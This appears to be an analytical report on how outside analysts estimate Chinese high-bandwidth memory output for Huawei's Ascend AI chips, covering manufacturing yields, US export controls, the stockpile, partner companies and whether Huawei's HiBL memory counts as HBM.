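# Estimates of how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei and its Chinese partners produce

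## How high-bandwidth memory is made and how its output is counted

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in nearly every advanced AI chip. It is a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory in computers, with a very wide connection to the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung dominate the market, and the American company Micron is the third large maker. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China. Huawei, the Chinese designer of the Ascend AI chips, has been building a domestic supply with other Chinese companies.

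Neither Huawei nor its Chinese partners publish production figures. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, wrote in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, even though Huawei was shipping its own HBM from an unnamed source. Published numbers for Huawei's output are therefore outsiders' inferences. Analysts either start from factory capacity and guess how much of the product works, or start from finished AI chips and infer how much HBM went into them.

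AI chips need HBM because processors have sped up much faster than memory has. A chip can finish its arithmetic and then sit idle until the next numbers arrive, a problem engineers call the "memory wall" (Zakaria, 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*). Language models constantly run into this problem because, to produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation so far from memory. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic limits the speed of most of this work.

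Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has 128 gigabytes of HBM, and the research group Epoch AI puts its bandwidth at about 3.2 terabytes a second. At that rate, reading the whole memory once takes 40 milliseconds, so a model that filled the memory and used all of it at every step could take at most 25 steps a second, however fast the processor. With half the bandwidth, it could take at most 12 or 13.

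### From wafer to finished chip

Production starts with a silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimeters across, on which a memory factory forms several hundred DRAM dies. A die is one rectangular piece of silicon holding a grid of memory cells. Dies for HBM need something that ordinary DRAM does without: through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical, metal-filled holes that carry signals and power from one layer of the stack to the next. Zakaria gives their width as 3 to 5 micrometers and their depth as less than 100. Etching machines cut the holes and other machines line and fill them. The factory then grinds the wafer thin enough to expose the metal and puts tiny solder bumps on both faces. (The top die in a stack needs no vias, since nothing sits above it.)

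An HBM line differs from an ordinary DRAM line mainly in having these extra machines, so the industry now quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity, as Patel and colleagues point out. A company with a very large DRAM factory can therefore have almost no HBM capacity.

Next, the manufacturer cuts up the wafers and bonds eight or more DRAM dies on top of a base die, which routes signals in and out of the stack. Samsung and Micron bond the layers one at a time with heat and pressure. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a molding compound. Either way, the finished stack should be tested before it is assembled with a processor. A defective stack would waste expensive space in the final assembly, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk by SK Hynix.

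That final assembly joins the stacks to the processor. A stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, far too many for a circuit board. The processor and the stacks therefore sit together on an interposer, a thin base with very dense wiring. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls its version CoWoS, and Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* put TSMC's share of world CoWoS capacity at about 90%.

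Trade reports use the word "packaging" both for stacking the memory dies and for joining the finished stacks to the processor. Each step has its own losses, and in China different companies may do the two steps. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make their own wafers and stack the dies themselves, but Chinese packaging firms are building lines to stack dies from another company's wafers, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a second SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). A wafer figure from one Chinese firm and a stacking figure from another may therefore describe the same memory, in which case adding them counts it twice.

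### The controls and the stockpile

Until the end of 2024, Huawei could do without Chinese HBM because its Ascend chips used stacks from Samsung and SK Hynix. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, announced on December 2, 2024, restricted this supply with the stated aim of slowing China's attempts to make its own advanced AI chips. The rule requires a license to send China any HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of area. By default, the government refuses licenses for Chinese companies.

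According to the rule's text, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. A stack of HBM2E, an older generation that made up much of Huawei's stock, delivers 460 gigabytes per second from a footprint of roughly 110 square millimeters. That is about 4 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, twice the limit. Patel and colleagues describe the controls as applying only to memory more advanced than HBM2E, which looks like a slip.

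Exporters had until December 31 to comply, and Chinese buyers stocked up before then. Patel and colleagues counted about 13 million foreign stacks that China had acquired in total. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline. A 910C takes eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

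That number is a ceiling, because it assumes that no chips fail in final assembly. It also covers all of China, and Huawei did not get all of the stock. Epoch AI adjusted for both by assigning Huawei 80% of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks, and assuming that 20% of chips fail in final assembly. It estimates that Huawei made 300,000 of the older 910B, which has half as much memory per chip, and 610,000 of the 910C in late 2024 and 2025. That production would have used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs, and in Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses them up during 2026. SemiAnalysis had expected a shortage by the end of 2025.

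Some foreign HBM still reaches China. The rule's HBM control covers loose stacks, while stacks already mounted beside a processor fall under separate limits on computing power. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that intermediaries were exploiting this gap by shipping HBM into China attached to other chips for buyers to desolder. The volume is unknown, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate "highly speculative". In early November 2026, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM. That is consistent with a nearly exhausted stockpile and a domestic supply too small to replace it.

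SemiAnalysis judged in September 2025 that Huawei could already obtain more processor dies than it had memory for. If that is still true, any increase in Chinese HBM output should lead fairly directly to more Ascend chips.

### Turning wafers into stacks

An estimate that starts from a factory uses some version of this formula:

*stacks per year = 12 × wafers per month × die sites per wafer × die yield × stacking yield ÷ dies per stack*

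Die yield is the share of DRAM dies that work when they come off the wafer. Stacking yield is the share of stacks that still work after bonding.

The number of die sites depends on the size of the die, and public sources allow a decent estimate of that size. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes a 16-gigabit die from a 16-gigabyte stack in an Nvidia processor. (Eight bits make a byte, so eight such dies hold 16 gigabytes.) Patel and colleagues give a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter for SK Hynix's HBM3, against 0.296 for the company's ordinary DDR4 memory. The vias in HBM3 take up a lot of room, which lowers its density. At 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, 16 gigabits occupy 100 square millimeters.

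A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. It fits roughly 640 complete dies of that size, not counting the partial ones around the rim. The gaps needed for the saw reduce that number slightly, so 600 is a reasonable round figure. A factory with a less dense process would make bigger dies and fit fewer on each wafer.

Stacking yield falls quickly as layers are added, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds 97% of the time, all eight layers in a stack succeed 0.97⁸ of the time, or 78%. At 99% per layer, the yield is 92%. A twelve-layer stack at 97% per layer yields 69%. Real yields can be lower, because small misalignments that are harmless low in the stack may add up toward the top.

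This example applies the formula to an imaginary factory that starts 1,000 wafers a month and builds eight-die stacks. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Running result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 wafers a month × 12 | 12,000 wafers a year |
| × 600 die sites | 7.2 million die sites |
| ÷ 8 dies per stack | 900,000 stacks at perfect yield |
| × 60% die yield | 540,000 stacks |
| × 78% stacking yield | about 423,000 good stacks |

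At a combined yield of 47%, more than half the potential output is lost. That yield may be generous for a Chinese factory at this stage. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported HBM3E yields of only 20% to 30% at ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, an analyst who assumes half the die yield estimates half as many stacks for the same factory.

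### What a production figure may refer to

In reports about Huawei's HBM, "capacity" or "output" can mean at least five different things. Planned capacity is what a company intends to build. Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), a foundry that makes HBM wafers for Huawei, had plans to ramp up in August 2025 while its line was still at research scale, according to Patel and colleagues. Installed capacity is the number of wafers that the existing machines could process if they ran full. The factory may start fewer wafers than that because it lacks orders or spare parts, or because engineers are still fixing the process. The formula uses the number of wafers started, and an analyst who uses planned capacity instead is estimating the output of a factory that may not exist yet.

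Good stacks are those left after die and stacking losses. Fewer stacks end up in finished chips, because when a chip fails in final assembly, its memory is generally lost too. The imaginary factory's 423,000 good stacks would be enough for about 53,000 910Cs, but at Epoch AI's 80% survival rate, about 42,000 of those chips would work.

Analysts can estimate production from Ascend shipments by counting the memory stacks inside the finished chips. This avoids guessing at wafer starts, but it includes foreign stacks and misses Chinese stacks that are in storage or went to another chip designer.

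Timing causes errors just as large. Suppose the imaginary factory expands steadily from zero at the start of January to 1,000 wafers a month at the end of December. A report in the last week of the year that it "runs at 1,000 wafers a month" would be accurate, but the factory would have started only about 6,000 wafers that year, not the 12,000 that rate implies. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip, so only the 2,000 or so wafers started by the end of July would be in chips by New Year, a sixth of that 12,000. Epoch AI also modeled how many Ascend chips Chinese HBM could support in 2026. Treating capacity figures as year-end rates and allowing for the production delay cut that estimate by three quarters.

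Stacks also hold different amounts of memory. AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* lists maximum capacities of 8 gigabytes for an HBM2 stack, 16 for HBM2E and 24 for HBM3. A million stacks could therefore hold enough memory for 62,500 chips of 128 gigabytes if each stack held 8 gigabytes, or for 187,500 if each held 24. Gigabytes are the better unit for comparing estimates, although a chip may not be able to use every kind of stack. According to Epoch AI, the 96-gigabyte version of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT needs a 24-gigabyte stack in each of its four memory positions, so the 16-gigabyte stacks left over from the Samsung stockpile do not fit it.

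## Which companies' output counts as Huawei's

Huawei does not acknowledge owning any memory factory, so anyone who estimates "Huawei's HBM" has to decide whose memory to count. There are three reasonable boundaries:

- **Controlled output** is HBM made by companies that Huawei leads or controls, including any that they sell to other chip designers.
- **Deliveries** are all the Chinese-made HBM that reaches Huawei, whoever makes it.
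- **Branded output** is memory sold under Huawei's own name.

Suppose a factory under Huawei's control makes 1 million stacks in a year and sells 200,000 of them to another chip designer. CXMT, an independent company, delivers 500,000 stacks to Huawei. Huawei puts its own name on the 800,000 it kept and on 100,000 of CXMT's. Huawei-controlled output is then 1 million stacks, deliveries to Huawei are 1.3 million, and Huawei-branded output is 900,000.

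Deliveries, plus any leftover foreign stacks, are the right measure for estimating how many Ascend chips Huawei can build. Controlled output matters more for judging whether Huawei could manage without independent suppliers. Branded output is the easiest to observe in finished products, but a brand name does not show who manufactured the product. For example, the Chinese foundry SMIC makes the Ascend processors that carry Huawei's name.

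This is how the companies in the reports stood in early December 2026:

| Company | What it does | Does Huawei lead or control it? | Does it deliver HBM to Huawei? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMC | Bonds wafers; makes no DRAM | Reported partner; both companies deny it | Unconfirmed |
| Fujian Jinhua | Makes DRAM | Reported member of a Huawei-led group | Unknown; small-scale output |
| SwaySure | DRAM startup | Reported; Huawei denies it | No reported deliveries |
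| Tongfu Microelectronics | Stacks dies that it buys | Reported partner only | Supplies Huawei, but perhaps not with HBM |
| JCET | Joins finished stacks to processors | Reported partner only | Makes no HBM |
| YMTC | Makes flash memory; plans DRAM | No | Not yet |
| CXMT | Makes DRAM and some HBM | No | Samples |

There is no column for branded output because Huawei has not named the maker of its memory.

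### The reports of 2024

In April 2024 The Information, an online technology publication, cited two people close to Huawei in reporting that the company was leading a group of Chinese chip companies that aimed to produce HBM by 2026 with government funding. According to TrendForce's *Progress Made in Chinese Consortium's Development of HBM* (2024), the group included the DRAM maker Fujian Jinhua and aimed to make HBM2, an older generation than the HBM2E in much of Huawei's foreign stock.

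In July, the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Huawei and XMC were developing HBM together, and that JCET and Tongfu would do the packaging that joins memory to processors. The South Korean *Chosun Daily* named the same four companies at about the same time, according to TrendForce's *Huawei and XMC Collaborate to Develop HBM* (2024). The two stories are similar enough that they may share a source, so it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence.

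Huawei called the story a "rumour", and XMC said it had no such collaboration and no timeline for one. XMC did not deny having its own HBM plans, and it had invited bids for an HBM line four months earlier. The denials weaken the story only slightly, because both companies would have had reasons to deny a real project. Huawei was already under US sanctions, and XMC had applied in May to sell shares to the public. SemiAnalysis later described XMC as making HBM wafers for Huawei, but no contract or filing linking the two companies has surfaced.

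Even if Huawei leads the group, as reported, that doesn't mean it owns the companies in it. XMC is a subsidiary of Yangtze Memory Technologies Holdings, the parent of China's main flash-memory maker, YMTC. TrendForce put the holding company's stake in XMC at about 68%. XMC's output could therefore count as Huawei's only if "controlled" means coordinated by Huawei rather than owned by it, in which case Fujian Jinhua's output might count too.

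### Who makes the DRAM

XMC makes logic chips, image sensors and a type of flash memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese foundry XMC aims to produce HBM memory*. It does not make DRAM. What it can offer is bonding. YMTC forms the storage cells and the control circuits of its flash memory on separate wafers and then joins the wafers face to face, and XMC is part of that production. The same technique could stack whole wafers of DRAM, which XMC would cut into finished stacks afterwards. But XMC would still have to get its DRAM from a supplier such as CXMT, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* pointed out in January 2026. (XMC could in principle make the base dies itself, because those are logic chips.)

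It is also unclear whether HBM from Tongfu, the world's third-largest contractor for assembling and testing chips, should count as Huawei's. Tongfu's best-known customer is the American chip designer AMD. Tom's Hardware's *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors* relayed a report by Japan's Nikkei that Tongfu was sending HBM2 samples to selected customers. Tongfu buys both the DRAM dies and the base dies for these stacks. Nikkei also described Tongfu as a supplier to Huawei, but Tongfu could be doing packaging work for Huawei other than HBM.

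Tongfu's dies may well come from CXMT. According to TechNode, Reuters reported in May 2024 that the two companies had developed sample HBM together and shown it to clients. An estimate that counts Tongfu as part of Huawei's group and CXMT as an outside supplier should therefore count each finished stack once and record the maker of its dies separately.

JCET reportedly does only the final assembly of memory and processor. It has shown a package designed to carry HBM, but final assembly doesn't add to the supply of HBM stacks, so JCET's capacity and yield belong in an estimate of Ascend chips.

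Fujian Jinhua makes DRAM, so it is the natural source of dies for a Huawei-led group. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that the company was working on HBM2E with an older manufacturing process. Its yields had improved, but output was still limited and mainly for verification and niche uses. HBM2E is better than the HBM2 that the group reportedly set out to make, but the quantities are probably too small to matter much for Huawei's Ascend chips.

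XMC may eventually get DRAM from YMTC, its corporate affiliate. TrendForce's *China's NAND Giant YMTC Reportedly Moves into HBM Using TSV* (2025) cites a September 2025 Reuters report that YMTC was developing through-silicon vias for HBM and considering DRAM production at a new factory in Wuhan. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output* (2026) cites a later Nikkei report that YMTC would use about half of the factory for DRAM. The factory should open around 2027, too late to have supplied the memory Huawei shipped in 2026. YMTC's two existing factories in Wuhan had a capacity of 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, but they make flash, so their capacity doesn't belong in an HBM estimate.

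### XMC's 3,000 wafers a month

XMC's March 2024 tender contains the most specific capacity figure for any company in the supposed Huawei group. XMC planned to install 16 sets of equipment and reach 3,000 wafers a month. That plan can be read in two ways, and the resulting upper limits on output differ by a factor of eight.

One possibility is that 3,000 DRAM wafers enter the line each month. With 600 die sites per wafer, eight dies per stack and perfect yield, the line could make at most 3,000 × 12 × 600 ÷ 8, or 2.7 million stacks a year. The other possibility is that 3,000 finished bonded wafers leave the line each month. Each would consist of eight DRAM wafers on top of a wafer of base dies and contain 600 complete stacks.

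| | 3,000 DRAM wafers | 3,000 bonded wafers |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafers needed per month | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| Stacks per year at perfect yield | 2.7 million | 21.6 million |
| Ascend 910Cs that could use them | about 340,000 | 2.7 million |

The last row assumes stacks of 16 gigabytes. If XMC is making 8-gigabyte HBM2 stacks, the number of chips halves.

The tender's wording suggests that the unit is bonded wafers. According to TrendForce, the tender was for research on advanced packaging and a production line, using "multi-wafer stacking" to make HBM. Such a line produces bonded wafers, and nothing in the description suggests a DRAM factory. But the published summaries do not define the unit. Counting bonded wafers would also mean that XMC has to process 24,000 DRAM wafers a month, or about 33 an hour around the clock, which looks like a lot for 16 sets of equipment. The resulting larger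 ceiling also exceeds the 13 million foreign stacks that China acquired before the controls.

No known supplier could send XMC 24,000 HBM-ready DRAM wafers a month. So although the tender's wording suggests bonded wafers, 2.7 million stacks is the more useful ceiling for an estimate, and even that requires a supplier of 3,000 DRAM wafers.

Bonding whole wafers also makes yield matter more. A manufacturer that cuts up its wafers first can test the dies and stack only the good ones, so at a 60% die yield it loses 40% of its potential output. A manufacturer that bonds whole wafers cannot remove the bad dies, so a stack works only if all eight dies in the same position are good. If defects are independent, 43% of stacks (0.9⁸) work at a 90% die yield. At a 60% yield only 1.7% work, and the ceiling of 21.6 million stacks falls to about 360,000 before any bonding losses. Real defects tend to cluster,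 for instance near the rim of the wafer, which would help somewhat. Still, this method needs DRAM from a mature, high-yield process, which is hard to find in China. XMC could avoid the problem by bonding tested dies one at a time, but that would mean giving up the technique in its tender.

Several secondhand accounts make the line look further along than it was. According to TechNode's summary of Reuters, corporate records showed that XMC began building the factory in February 2024, but TrendForce's summary of the same story said the plant was due to begin operating that month. TrendForce's July article dated the tender to March 2023, a year too early. Tom's Hardware, in its article on Tongfu, said XMC was ramping up HBM2 production in March 2024, when XMC was still asking for bids.

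SemiAnalysis described XMC's high-bandwidth memory line as research-scale in 2025. By January 2026 XMC had bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware, but it was still developing its through-silicon vias and its progress was unclear. Liang and Li's *XMC steps into key stage of China's silicon-on-insulator foundry drive* reported that the updated prospectus for XMC's planned share listing highlighted 3D integration, the general term for stacking chips. The listing might have brought more disclosure, but XMC withdrew its application on May 19, 2026, after waiting about 20 months, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Flash Memory Giant YMTC Starts Shanghai IPO Preparations*. No public teardown has identified an XMC stack in a product. The most likely explanation is that the line has not reached volume production, although a secret production line would leave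 a similar public record.

### SwaySure and the factories Huawei denies

SwaySure, a Shenzhen company, formally belongs to the city. It was founded in March 2022 with 5 billion yuan of registered capital, all controlled by the city's state-owned assets, according to Wang (2022), in *SwaySure Yukio Sakamoto to Break into DRAM Industry*. But in May 2025 DIGITIMES relayed South Korean reports that Huawei directly or indirectly controlled SwaySure and six other chip companies, with 11 factories among the seven.

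A more specific report followed in July 2026, that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were building a DRAM factory together in Shenzhen (Li, 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*). tbreak traced the details to a single account on X and gave the planned capacity as about 140,000 wafers a month. The technology site Wccftech, which had helped to spread the story, put its confidence in it at 55%. Some of the leak may also have been old news. It said a former executive of the Japanese DRAM maker Elpida was joining as a strategist, but SwaySure had already hired Elpida's former president, Yukio Sakamoto, in 2022.

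Huawei denies the claims, but TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) calls the evidence for them "mounting" and cites the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, as the strongest support. The argument is that US officials would not have listed these companies as Huawei affiliates without concluding that they operate as one network. The listing is evidence of a connection, since the officials may have intelligence that the public lacks, but it is much weaker evidence about what SwaySure's factories produce, and it includes no output figures.

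The 140,000 wafers should not be included in HBM estimates, even if the leak is accurate, because they are for ordinary DRAM. The factory would use a 28-nanometer process, much coarser than the 16-nanometer one CXMT uses for HBM3, and would need extra machines to make the vias that HBM requires. Using the figure in the formula would give 126 million stacks a year, nearly ten times China's entire stockpile of foreign HBM.

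### CXMT and Huawei's own brand

CXMT is the clearest example of a company that Huawei does not control but whose memory could still count as a delivery to Huawei. CXMT (2025) stated in its listing filing that it had no controlling shareholder and that its largest investor held 21.67%. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in October 2025 that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026.

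That schedule slipped. In its January bulletin, TrendForce attributed delays in mass production to technical obstacles and pressure to use Chinese equipment. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a more advanced generation. In late October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that production would start within two months. Both reports could be true if the earlier output was a trial run. CXMT's yield was less than half of SK Hynix's, which was about 70%. Analysts also have to guess how much of CXMT's output Huawei will get, because other Chinese chip designers want it too.

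Memory sold under Huawei's own name, such as the HBM it announced for the Ascend 950PR, is harder to attribute because its source is unknown. Huawei could be buying dies from any of these DRAM makers, or from an unreported supplier, and selling the finished memory as its own. The same stack could then count both as a CXMT delivery and as Huawei-branded output.

Huawei is doing some of the design work. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that, at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027, Huawei would present a new HBM design with twice the data-pin density of Samsung's and SK Hynix's current products. It is unclear how close that design is to production, or which company would manufacture it.

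## What Huawei announced in 2025 and whether it is high-bandwidth memory

Huawei first announced HBM under its own name on September 18, 2025, when Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, spoke at its annual conference in Shanghai. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, promised "two proprietary HBMs" for two chips that use the same processor die. HiBL 1.0 would go into the Ascend 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 into the Ascend 950DT.

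The chips need different memory because Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. In prefill, a language model reads the user's whole prompt in one pass. The chip uses each weight it fetches on many tokens at once, so prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory bandwidth. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed. Xu described HiBL as a low-cost HBM, more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E.

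| | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
| Planned release | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Memory and bandwidth per chip | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 144 GB, 4 TB/s |
| Smaller version | 112 GB, 1.4 TB/s | 96 GB, 4 TB/s |

The published speech gives figures for HiZQ but not for HiBL. The HiBL figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025). The smaller versions come from later Huawei documents. *Ascend 910*, an online reference page, cites a Huawei white paper for the 112-gigabyte version, and Epoch AI reports the 96-gigabyte one.

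Xu did not say who would make either memory, what process they would use, how the memory would be packaged with the processor, or how much of it Huawei expected to get. The closest he came to giving a volume was announcing a computing cluster of more than 520,000 950DTs, due on the market in the fourth quarter of 2026. One such cluster would need about 75 million gigabytes of HiZQ and more than twice as many 950DTs as Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM could support in all of 2026. Huawei can put a cluster on the market without having the memory to build one, so the announcement is poor evidence of memory supply.

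"Proprietary" means only that Huawei controls the design or the specification. Huawei may have designed the DRAM dies, designed only the interface, or given a supplier a performance target and put its own name on the result. Press coverage soon changed the word to "in-house" (Tom's Hardware) and "self-developed" (Chinese media relayed by TrendForce). Both are easy to read as "made by Huawei", which nothing in the speech supports.

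### The case against HiBL

HiBL went on sale on March 20, 2026, in the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with the 112-gigabyte version of the 950PR. But Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM and thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper, slower DRAM used in phones.

HiBL is unlikely to be leftover Samsung memory with a new label, partly because of its speed. The 950PR has as much memory as the older 910C, 128 gigabytes, but half the bandwidth, and Huawei would have had little reason to run Samsung's stacks at half the speed they reach in the 910C.

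HiBL could still be HBM, though. The smaller 950PR has exactly seven eighths of the larger one's memory and bandwidth, as one would expect if both had eight memory modules and the smaller had one switched off. Each module would then hold 16 gigabytes and deliver 200 gigabytes a second. A module with 256 data lines running at 6.4 gigabits per second, a normal speed for LPDDR5, would deliver 205 gigabytes a second. So would an HBM stack with the usual 1,024 lines at 1.6 gigabits per second, the speed of some early HBM2. The published bandwidth therefore fits both types of memory. Epoch AI itself compares the 950PR to an Nvidia workstation card, the RTX Pro 6000, which also reaches 1.6 terabytes a second but uses GDDR7, a graphics memory that sits on an ordinary circuit board.

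The layout of the 950PR is better evidence, if an unconfirmed photograph of the chip is real. Epoch AI examined the photograph, which shows two compute dies in the middle, with what look like input-output dies on either side. Large modules that seem to be memory sit above and below, too far from the compute dies for HBM, whose dense wiring works only over short distances. LPDDR has far fewer connections and tolerates longer ones. However, identifying components by their outlines involves some guesswork.

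Epoch AI also argues from timing. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. At eight modules each, that is 6 million modules, more than twice the 2.7 million stacks a year that XMC's planned line could make at perfect yield. If HiBL is Chinese-made HBM, China must have a large, unreported HBM production line.

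Epoch AI also suggests that, instead of using standard LPDDR, CXMT may have designed a custom DRAM, or a hybrid of DRAM and HBM, for Huawei. Memory makers normally follow the standards of the industry body JEDEC so that their products fit many customers' chips, but a supplier that designs for a single customer has less need to. A custom design would explain why Huawei calls the memory proprietary. It also fits the bandwidth at least as well as standard LPDDR does, since a module with 256 data lines is much wider than the usual phone part. Epoch AI first presents LPDDR as the likely answer and the custom design as another possibility, but later in the same report it states without qualification that the 950PR's memory is LPDDR.

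The evidence that the memory is HBM is mostly Huawei's own label. Nasir's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* and several Chinese reports call the card's memory HBM, but they appear to repeat the company's description rather than examine the product. One TrendForce article, summarizing the Chinese site Mydrivers, uses the term HBM only for HiZQ and calls HiBL a "memory system".

A teardown could settle whether the 950PR's memory is high-bandwidth memory, because a cross-section would show whether the modules contain stacked dies with through-silicon vias and whether they sit on an interposer. Outsiders learned what was in the previous chip, the 910C, from a teardown. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reported foreign components in a product that Huawei presented as its own. For the 950PR, Epoch AI cites only the photograph.

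HiBL is therefore probably not HBM in the usual sense, mainly because of the timing. It may not even meet the US export rule's threshold for HBM, which is a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A 200-gigabyte-per-second module with the footprint of an HBM2E stack, about 110 square millimeters, would have a density of about 1.8.

### HiZQ looks like the real thing

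The evidence suggests that HiZQ is high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's documentation shows four memory stacks in the 950DT, so each stack must deliver about 1 terabyte a second. That is five times as much as a HiBL module delivers and far more than any LPDDR package can.

The smaller version of the chip has 96 gigabytes of memory and keeps the full 4 terabytes a second. If Huawei had made it by switching off one faulty stack out of four, it would have 108 gigabytes and 3 terabytes a second. Epoch AI infers that Huawei uses shorter stacks on the same connections, with eight DRAM dies in each instead of twelve. The capacities are consistent with this, since 24 gigabytes per stack over eight dies and 36 gigabytes over twelve both come to 3 gigabytes per die.

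Epoch AI treats HiZQ as HBM3-class or better. It may be better, because the HBM3 standard allows at most 819 gigabytes a second per stack. Four stacks would reach only 3.3 terabytes a second, which is less than HiZQ's bandwidth, so HiZQ needs either the faster HBM3E or a connection that departs from the standard. CXMT was making HBM3E only in small quantities in 2026, which is one reason to expect few 950DTs that year.

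It is hard to tell how many Huawei has shipped. In September 2026 it said that its Ascend 950 SuperPoDs, large systems that link many chips together, had entered commercial use at scale. The summary of 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes more than 1,000 deployments to the 950 systems, but the body gives that number for Ascend SuperPoDs of every generation. Huawei had already deployed more than 300 older ones a year earlier. Some of the 950 systems may use the 950PR, since Huawei planned SuperPoD servers for that chip too.

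### What the definition does to the count

In Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, the amount of HBM depends heavily on whether HiBL counts as HBM. The estimates include 750,000 950PRs, a figure from the reported shipping plan, and 240,000 950DTs, which is Epoch AI's own estimate of how many chips HBM from CXMT and XMC could support.

| | 950PR with HiBL | 950DT with Chinese HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2026 | 750,000 | 240,000 |
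| Memory per chip | 128 GB | 96 GB |
| Total memory | 96 million GB | 23 million GB |
| Total bandwidth | 1.2 million TB/s | 0.96 million TB/s |

An analyst who takes Huawei's label at face value would count 119 million gigabytes of Huawei-branded HBM from these chips, while one who accepts Epoch AI's reading would count 23 million. The counts differ fivefold even though both assume the same number of chips. The difference of 96 million gigabytes is the 950PR's memory, and it is an upper figure because the Atlas 350 uses a version of the 950PR with less memory. If every 950PR had 112 gigabytes, their total would be 84 million.

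In total, the 950PRs hold about four times as much memory as the 950DTs but have only 1.25 times the bandwidth. Since bandwidth is the reason to pay for HBM, counting gigabytes overstates the contribution of HiBL, the memory in the 950PRs.

The larger count would also mislead anyone using it to judge China's factories. If HiBL is a form of LPDDR, it comes from ordinary DRAM lines, and 96 million gigabytes of it would not show how well China can etch vias and bond stacks. HiBL still affects how many AI chips Huawei can sell, so it is best to report it on a separate line.

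### Who supplies the memory

More than a year after the announcement, Huawei has not named a supplier. Downing noted in November that Huawei ships its own HBM although no Chinese company produces HBM in volume. That is hard to explain if HiBL is HBM, but it makes sense if most of the memory Huawei ships under its own name is something else.

CXMT is the obvious candidate for both memories, given its size, but that is an inference from capacity. XMC and SwaySure are possible too.

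Huawei's next generation of AI chips may depend on foreign memory suppliers again. In September 2026 Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is nine months earlier than Xu had planned for the 960 series. In early November, The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers the chip would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory because Chinese manufacturers could not make enough HBM. It also reported that Huawei had asked some of these customers to find the memory themselves.

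Samsung and SK Hynix replied that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, according to Stan. Neither reply rules out sales through intermediaries. The story relies on unnamed sources and has no shipment volumes to use in an estimate. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year, which suggests a severe shortage.

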